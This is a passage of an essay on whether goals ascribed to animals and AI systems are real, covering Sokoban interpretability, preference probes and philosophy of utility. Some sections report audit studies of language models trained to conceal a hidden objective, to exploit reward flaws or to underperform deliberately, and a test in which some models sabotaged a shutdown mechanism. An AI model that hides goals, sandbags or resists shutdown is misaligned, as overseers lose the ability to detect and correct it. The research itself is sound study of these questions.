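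In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The network played as though it planned ahead, and it solved more puzzles when it had time to compute before moving.

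Their probes predicted, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, or that no box would leave it again. Together these predictions formed a route from each box to a target. The routes improved as the network computed, and when an obvious route was blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one that worked.

To test whether these plans guided the network's moves, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which a box could take either a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Adding these patterns at the last layer made the network solve the level by the long route 80.6% of the time. Patterns from untrained probes did so 4.1% of the time. When the player itself had two routes to choose from, the figures were 98.8% and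 27.8%.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar network builds its plans. Particular channels stood for particular directions, so the researchers could read the plan without a probe. When they erased the memory of 59 such channels, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing that of a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

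The network starts a plan by activating squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its connections then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps so that another path can grow. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4.

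This comes close to a complete mechanistic account because it identifies the parts, what they do and how they combine to produce a move, although 21 of the channels had no clear function. It also explains why the network turns only when it cannot go straight on, a preference that might have puzzled an observer. The connections that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it.

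Some of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled mark where the targets are, and others hold the plan, but none represents the aim of getting boxes onto targets. That aim seems to lie in the connections that start paths at boxes and targets and join those paths. A researcher who looked only for an activation representing the aim might find none, even though the network reliably gets the boxes onto the targets.

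### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, that would treat beliefs and goals separately. It aims to find a system's attitudes, such as belief or desire, to propositions, such as that it is raining. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Ideally, it would also include the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

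A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Many of these entries correspond to recognisable concepts. One entry in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. But finding concepts is not enough to identify a goal, because "kill" and "humans" would both be active whether a system was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

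Probes can find some of the propositions a network represents. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

Chalmers doubts that probes will extend easily from beliefs to goals. To train a probe for the position of a piece, researchers need to know where the piece is, and nobody has a comparable record of a network's goals. In the grid world, Arghal and colleagues could check the probe's output for the goal square because they had placed the square themselves. The probe showed that the model represented the location of the square marked as the goal, but a model might represent that location without having the goal of reaching it.

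One solution is to use the model's choices as the record. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in a language model's activations that is associated with its preferences between tasks. The experimenters controlled which of two tasks the model chose by adding this direction to the words describing one task and subtracting it from those describing the other. This worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other benign, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering was most effective at layer 23, which was again different from the layer where the probe was best at reading preferences in new settings (layer 32).

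This is closer to a utility inside the network than anything found in the grid world, because changing it changed the choice but not the apparent facts. To meet the standard applied to the monkeys' neurons, it would also have to keep tracking value in other contexts. Zhou and Ackerman's writing contests would be a good test, because the models in them worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked highly.

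Chalmers notes that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents how the model reached its answer and leaves out important steps. It is therefore an unreliable thought log, even though it already consists of propositions.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing experiments test whether access to a model's internals helps people find its goal. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective. In a separate experiment that year, auditors who could only interact with models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

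Auditing exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because the auditors learn the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator and tested it on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The models were also trained not to admit to the behaviour.

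The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most conditions it also had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the success rates were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from another AI model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
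| Forcing the first words of the answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools required no access to the model's internals. One of them had the model write users' messages, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and uncovered its favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

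Tools that used the internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator detected this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with two of the tools that used no internals. For models with the stronger training against confession, access to internals made the investigator slightly less successful on average.

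Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often made poor use of what a tool revealed. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. A more capable investigator might therefore benefit more from the same tools.

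Access to internals has been more useful for other questions. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering often revealed substantial bias in models' predictions when tests of inputs and outputs showed little. Many of AuditBench's hidden behaviours, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, are habits of speech more than goals. The benchmark shows which tools helped one investigator discover behaviour that someone had trained into a model. The researchers acknowledge that a goal that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be harder to find, because narrow training like AuditBench's tends to leave unusually clear traces.

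### Different mechanisms for the same goal

Some philosophers doubt that a goal must take any particular form inside a system. Different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A probe that detects the pursuit of cheese in one network might therefore fail in another, or miss a second mechanism in the same network.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then used linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict, from each network's raw weights, which task it had learned. Neither type did better than chance. They argue that the tasks were not directly encoded in the weights, though they accept that the result might be due to the type of classifier.

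The experiment supports a much narrower conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two groups of networks behave differently, the difference must be in their weights. One could find it by running each network on examples from both tasks and checking which it sorts correctly. Raw weights are also particularly hard to interpret. If a network has ten units in its middle layer, they can be arranged in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing the function it computes, and a classifier with 1,000 examples can hardly learn to ignore all these differences. The probes in the maze and Sokoban studies avoided this problem by reading the activations of a single network. Sorting points into two groups is also a very weak example of having a goal.

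Some evidence suggests that similar training produces similar mechanisms. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other, independently trained Sokoban networks. But all of these networks had the same design and learned the same game, so the finding does not show that a language model and a bird would represent a goal in the same way.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a mouse study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which found neurons that track progress through a task. They infer from it that an animal can reach a goal without representing the goal. The Sokoban network may do the same, if its goal lies in the connections that build its plans.

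Their other objection is that the environment partly determines what an agent's goal is. A mouse may be searching for cheese even though its brain registers only a search for something yellow. An astronaut may be travelling to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. Even a complete record of what happens inside the mouse or the astronaut would not fully identify the goal.

Chalmers accepts that the environment can matter. He suggests that researchers either include facts about a system's surroundings when they interpret it, or describe its goal in terms that depend only on its internal states. For the mouse, the second kind of description could be "the yellow thing around here".

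## Where the cases agree and differ: are ascribed goals real?

Philosophers and economists disagree about what it takes for a system to have a goal, and the cases can help test their views. In each case, an observer could summarise much of the behaviour with a utility function or a simple goal, but nearly every summary failed somewhere. Some rows of the table combine several experiments, and the last row combines several models.

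| Case | Behaviour observed | Utility or goal ascribed | Found inside | What the description missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | Chases moths by sonar | Wants to catch the moth | Brain areas that extract range and direction from echoes | No clear failure, but it leaves out experience |
| Starling | Walks or flies for food | Net energy gained per second | Not examined | How long the birds rest |
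| Hummingbird | Chooses among flowers with variable nectar | A fixed utility for each flower | Not examined | Reversals when a third flower appears |
| Worm | Divides its feeding between two bacteria | A utility function with two fitted numbers | Sensory neurons that respond to changes in food, but no value signal | Circular preferences among odours |
| Rat | Presses a lever for food | Gets as much food as possible | Separate brain regions for habits and goal-directed actions | Continued pressing for spoiled food |
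| Monkey | Chooses between juices | A relative value for each juice | Neurons that track the value of each offer | A bias towards the second juice offered |
| Simulated mouse | Moves through mazes | Seeks cheese | Channels that track the cheese | Trips to the corner where the cheese used to be |
| Language model | Picks one of two outcomes | A utility for each outcome | A direction in the activations that shifts choices between tasks | No better work for preferred outcomes |

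Some of these failures only show that a description was too broad. Net energy gain predicts how a starling travels for food but not how long it rests, so a biologist can keep the claim about travel and drop the one about rest. The description of the rat failed more seriously, because once the food had lost its value, it wrongly predicted lever pressing, the behaviour it was meant to explain. Whether such a failure means that the goal was never real depends on what we take an ascribed goal to be.

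### Behaviourism: a summary of choices

In their 2008 defence of what they called "mindless economics", the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the most minimal answer, that a utility function only represents a pattern of choices. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) attribute three claims to Gul and Pesendorfer: economists should test theories only against choices, treat two theories that predict the same choices as the same theory, and ideally represent choices as maximising something.

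*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) defends the behavioural reading of preference without denying that choices have mental causes. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If a preference is just a pattern of choice, one theory covers all these people and animals as long as their choices are consistent.

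Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be ordinary mental states. We explain why someone drinks coffee by citing a desire for coffee. But to describe all of that person's choices consistently, a theorist may need a preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when they are not late and there is enough left for their flatmate. Few people form an attitude to anything so specific before drinking coffee. The hummingbirds strengthen this argument. A utility function that fitted all their choices might have to treat "a medium-variance flower, offered beside a high-variance one, when reserves are low" as a separate option to rank. An observer may need that category, but it is hard to believe the bird has an attitude to it.

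Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that theories with the same predictions are the same theory is much harder to defend. Dietrich and List object that it confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. A behaviourist can answer this objection in the rat's case, because a rat with a habit and a rat with a goal would behave differently after the food was spoiled. That answer fails for the two imaginary brains in the juice experiments. One added up each option's features before comparing the totals, and the other compared the options feature by feature. A neuroscientist could tell them apart, even though they would always make the same choices.

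### Can a pattern of choices explain a choice?

If preferences are patterns of choice, explaining a choice by a preference looks circular. The monkey takes the grape juice because it prefers grape, but on this view, preferring grape just means tending to take it. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, calls this the causal explanation objection. Its premises are that revealed preferences are dispositions to behave in certain ways and that such dispositions cannot causally explain choices.

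The economist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference, calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to say that someone chooses an option because its utility is higher. He argues that economists assign the option a higher utility because the person chose it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks instead that preferences combine with beliefs to cause choices, and that only a mental state could do this.

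Vredenburgh rejects the second premise, using a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. In her version, dogs and cats occupy the squares of a grid. Each animal stays if at least a fraction F of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. If F is 0.4, a dog with eight neighbours stays if four are dogs and leaves if only three are. When the two groups are about equal in size and share the same threshold, the pattern stays random if F is below 1/3 and becomes segregated if it is above.

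The threshold F is a behavioural disposition, and the model does not specify what produces it. Some dogs may dislike cats, while others may enjoy mixed company as long as they aren't too heavily outnumbered. Whatever its source, changing F changes the final pattern. On a widely held account of causal explanation, one thing helps to explain another if changing the first would change the second, so the disposition helps to explain the segregation.

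Vredenburgh accepts that a psychological account often explains a single person's choice better than a disposition does. But a disposition can be the better explanation when many different states of mind would produce it, when researchers cannot separate the chooser's contribution from that of its surroundings, or when the surroundings leave little room for choice. In Herbert Simon's example, an ant's winding path across a beach reflects the shape of the beach more than any complexity in the ant.

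The worms that fed on normal and elongated bacteria fit this answer well. They entered both kinds of patch at the same rate but left the elongated bacteria sooner, which explains how they ended up distributed across the dish. Suppose they stayed 11 minutes on normal patches and 9 on elongated ones. Once the numbers settled, 55% of the worms on food (11/20) would be on the normal bacteria, whatever made each worm leave.

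Vredenburgh's defence is less useful for explaining one rat's lever presses. If an experimenter pushed the rat's paw onto the lever, this would not by itself give the rat a reason to press again. To change its later presses together, the experimenter has to change something that causes them, such as how much the rat values the food. The defence therefore works for patterns across a group, but the devaluation experiments were meant to explain the individual rat's tendency to press.

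### Mentalism: preferences as unobserved causes

Dietrich and List think we should believe in preferences for the same reason physicists believe in electrons. Electrons cannot be seen directly, but the best theories in physics require them. The best theories of choice likewise contain functions that play the roles of preferences and beliefs. Playing such a role is at least a sign of a mental state, so unless we have independent reason to doubt the theories, we should provisionally treat these states as real. They can be real even if the utility function simplifies them.

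This position keeps much of the generality that Thoma wants, because states defined by their roles can have very different mechanisms in people and pigeons. It also makes more evidence relevant. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, neither Tony nor Vince gives money to a Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give and regrets that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is a reason to expect him to contribute if his neighbours did. An economist who considered only choices would have to wait until the neighbours contributed to see whether Tony would too.

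The monkey experiments support mentalism fairly well, because the activity of value neurons changed with the monkeys' preferences, and applying electric current to the same brain area shifted their choices as predicted. Something in the monkey therefore seems to play part of the role that utility has in the theory.

The worm case shows why a good fit alone isn't enough to draw this conclusion. A utility function fitted the worm's feeding data, but so did a description of how it responds to relative food density, and nobody has found a value signal. Dietrich and List can treat the steering model as a reason to doubt the utility theory. They could also say that the steering circuit plays the role of a preference, but then a thermostat might have preferences too. Vredenburgh notes the common objection that defining mental states by their roles attributes minds to systems that intuitively lack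 them.

### Moscati: rules of thumb are as-if models too

The economist Ivan Moscati objects that Dietrich and List's argument depends on a well-established theory of choice, and that there isn't one. Expected utility theory describes people as having utilities or preferences, while other theories describe them as following rules of thumb without any utilities. If we treated the contents of every respectable theory as real, we would have to believe both that people have utilities and that they don't.

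Supporters of rules of thumb often say that their models describe the real process of choice, while utility theories describe people only as if they maximised something. Moscati argues that the rules are as-if models too. One of his main examples is the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006. For gambles that can only win money, it works as follows:

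1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize, or if those are equal, the one with the better chance of winning it.

The rule reproduces the common answers to Allais's problem. In the first choice, the worst outcomes are $2,400 and nothing, which differ by more than $250, so the rule selects the certain money. In the second, both worst outcomes are nothing and their chances are nearly equal, at 66% and 67%, so the rule compares the top prizes and selects the gamble on $2,500.

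But a good fit does not show that people follow these steps. The rule's supporters say that people do not use it when one gamble has at least twice the expected value of the other. Moscati points out that people would then have to work out both expected values before they knew whether to use the rule. They would also have to calculate a tenth of the largest prize, which few of us notice ourselves doing. The rule also ignores intermediate outcomes, although experiments suggest that people take them into account. Simpler rules are easier to follow but predict people's choices less well.

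People might make the calculations unconsciously, but Moscati argues that the only support for such a process would be that it accounts for their choices, which is the kind of support as-if models have. He does not want economists to abandon these models, since a fictional mechanism can still help them organise their findings and predict the effects of changes. He calls his position "as-if mentalism" because it keeps psychological terms without assuming that they refer to anything in the mind.

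This is a good criticism of some explanations of animal choice. A hummingbird that ranked flowers by sweetness and volume would show the observed effects of the decoys, but the evidence for this rule is that it fits the choices. Moscati's argument about unconscious processes is weaker when researchers have evidence besides choices and introspection, as they did from the electrodes in the monkeys. Difficulty with sums is also a poor guide to what a system's parts can compute. The Sokoban network extends its planned paths through numerical operations in its connections, although we wouldn't expect it to do arithmetic on request. Moscati limits his conclusion to the current state of decision theory and allows that better evidence could change it.

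### Interpretationism: the intentional stance

Daniel Dennett tried to avoid choosing between treating ascribed goals as useful fictions and treating them as hidden causes of behaviour. One can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits (the physical stance), from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then working out which move would be rational (the intentional stance). Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is no further fact about whether it has them.

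Without some restriction, inferring goals from behaviour would lead us to ascribe goals to stones. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. The description may contain errors, as long as the description and its corrections together are still shorter than the list.

In the corridor example, a list of 1,000 moves to the left or right takes 1,000 bits. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, someone who knows where the cheese was can record the moves in about 722 bits, plus a short statement of the goal. The saving of 278 bits is MacDermott and colleagues' score for 1,000 moves, in different units. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the mouse does saves nothing, because it has to contain the whole list.

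By this test, the starlings' net rate is a real pattern, because one formula predicted eleven indifference points even though nobody had identified the mechanism. For language models, a desire to do what the user asks may be a better candidate for a real pattern than a ranking of outcomes, because it seems to summarise more of the behaviour.

The test does not distinguish the cheese-loving mouse from the cheese-hating one, because both behave the same way. An interpretationist can rule out the cheese-hater because the intentional stance assumes rationality, and a mouse that always sought what it hated would be irrational. But if the method assumes that the mouse is rational, the mouse's behaviour cannot be evidence that it is. Dennett accepted that two interpretations may sometimes fit the behaviour equally well, with no further fact that makes one of them correct.

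### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for any view on which behaviour alone determines what a system's mind is like. The machine's programmers list every conversation that two people could type within an hour and in which one of them always replies sensibly. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next sentence. After the questioner replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

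The machine can respond sensibly to anything the questioner types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they are not evidence that this person can play chess.

Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His argument excludes only processes like the machine's, so he would count Martians as intelligent even if they reasoned quite differently from humans. In reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. One might object, for example, that the machine has nothing to say after an hour. Block answers that the programmers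 could in principle prepare a list for a conversation of any fixed length.

Nobody could build the machine. Even if the questioner had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, the list would need 1,000^30, or 10^90, conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. But researchers study existing systems, and a system that responds well in enough new situations must be doing something more compact than looking up answers. The Sokoban network, for example, had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, so a table of those boards would not have helped it solve a 40-by-40 one.

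The mouse in the corridor, however, needs a table with only two entries, one for cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right. A larger table could pass the rat's devaluation test if it had separate entries for rats that had and hadn't become ill after eating. So the test rules out a single stored value for pressing, but not every process that lacks a desire. An interpretationist can either accept that such a table has goals or add a requirement about how the system produces its behaviour. Adding that requirement means giving up the claim that successful prediction is enough for having goals.

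### Mechanism: a goal with working parts

In *No revolution necessary*, Craver and Alexandrova (2008) argue that neuroeconomics should look for mechanisms. They do not want neuroscience to replace economics, but they also don't think economists can ignore it. They consider the search for mechanisms worthwhile if it changes how economists think about decisions or how neuroscientists think about the brain. A stricter mechanist would say that a utility function explains a choice only if its quantities correspond to working parts of the chooser.

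The best argument for this view comes from mistakes. Recordings could show that the monkeys' bias towards the second juice arose in the comparison and not in the values, which the choices alone could not show. In the worms, knowing which neurons detect which odours helped researchers predict a new inconsistency.

The Sokoban network is a problem for the strict version of the view, because its aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in its path-building connections rather than in a separate channel. If only a separate part can count as a goal, the network has no goal, yet ascribing the box-moving goal to it helps predict what it will do when an obstacle blocks a route. A mechanist can count the arrangement of connections as the goal, but that makes "corresponding to a working part" a much looser requirement.

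Dietrich and List object more generally that even if everything a mind does depends on the brain, descriptions of brain processes need not always give the best explanation, because an account of one starling's neurons might not apply to another starling.

### Three levels of evidence

Because the four views disagree about what a goal is, they also require different evidence for one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a useful way to sort this evidence. They were writing about studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, and they distinguish three levels:

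- Behavioural evidence shows how often a system does something in a specified test.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some further effect that matters for safety.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, by changing a suspected cause and testing other explanations.

In one experiment, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the instructions told them to allow it. This was evidence of resistance to shutdown, but it was not enough to show a drive for self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Even claims about behaviour alone depend on how it is measured. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of answers, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI judge they used and how they treated borderline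 scores.

All eight cases support claims about behaviour, as long as they specify the conditions, such as a starling choosing between walking and flying or a language model being forced to choose between outcomes.

For animals, the nearest equivalent of functional evidence would be evidence that a preference affects feeding or survival, and there is less of it. Worms stored less fat when they ate elongated bacteria, so avoiding these bacteria probably helps them feed. But the reversals in hummingbirds' preferences may do the birds little harm in the wild, and the bat, rat and juice experiments addressed other questions. The simulated mouse's attraction to the corner clearly matters, because it can make the mouse miss the cheese. Zhou and Ackerman found no effect of language models' preferences on the models' written work, though an earlier study found that preferences matched the models'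 advice about donations.

Researchers can sometimes get causal-mechanistic evidence without examining the internals of an animal or AI system. Gupta and colleagues count a training signal or a prompt as a possible cause, and by the same reasoning the devaluation experiments show that a rat's pressing can depend on the value of the food. Feeding experiments with starlings support a causal role for hunger, and field experiments with hummingbirds support a causal role for feeding conditions. None of these experiments identifies the internal process that produces the behaviour.

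Other experiments changed something inside the animal or AI system, and they support narrow claims about the rat's striatum, the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, the worm's response to odours, the simulated mouse's cheese channels and a language model's choices between tasks. The steering model of the worm's food choices is still a proposal. Recordings and flight behaviour do not show that a representation of the moth guides the bat's chase.

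Gupta and colleagues do not treat the levels as a ladder, since a study can identify a narrow cause without showing any wider effect. They suggest that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring an AI system, but that a safety argument that must hold in new conditions needs causal-mechanistic evidence. They say claims about intent need it too. A behaviourist who takes "intent" to mean only a pattern of choices would disagree, because good behavioural evidence would then be enough. Mentalists and mechanists take it to mean something that produces the pattern, so they need evidence about causes.

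### When the two accounts compete

An as-if description and a mechanistic account compete when they make different predictions about the same behaviour. In the worm, for example, only the steering model predicts that an added odour could change how the animal divides its feeding. A description of the simulated mouse that mentions only cheese and the number of steps leaves out its attraction to cheese on the other side of a wall. An observer could improve the predictions by adding straight-line distance to the utility function, but the function would then be a less natural description of a mouse that just wants cheese.

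The accounts can also be rivals when they predict the same choices. The claim that a monkey's brain adds up the features of each juice before comparing the totals is about the process, so neural recordings can refute it. The same recordings would not refute the claim that the monkey's choices only fit a sum of those features.

In other cases, the two accounts answer different questions. The blue jay's short-sighted rule explains why it takes the smaller, quicker meal in the laboratory, while the rule's success when food comes in patches may explain why jays have it. So "the jay maximises its food intake" is false of its choices in the laboratory, but may help explain where the rule came from.
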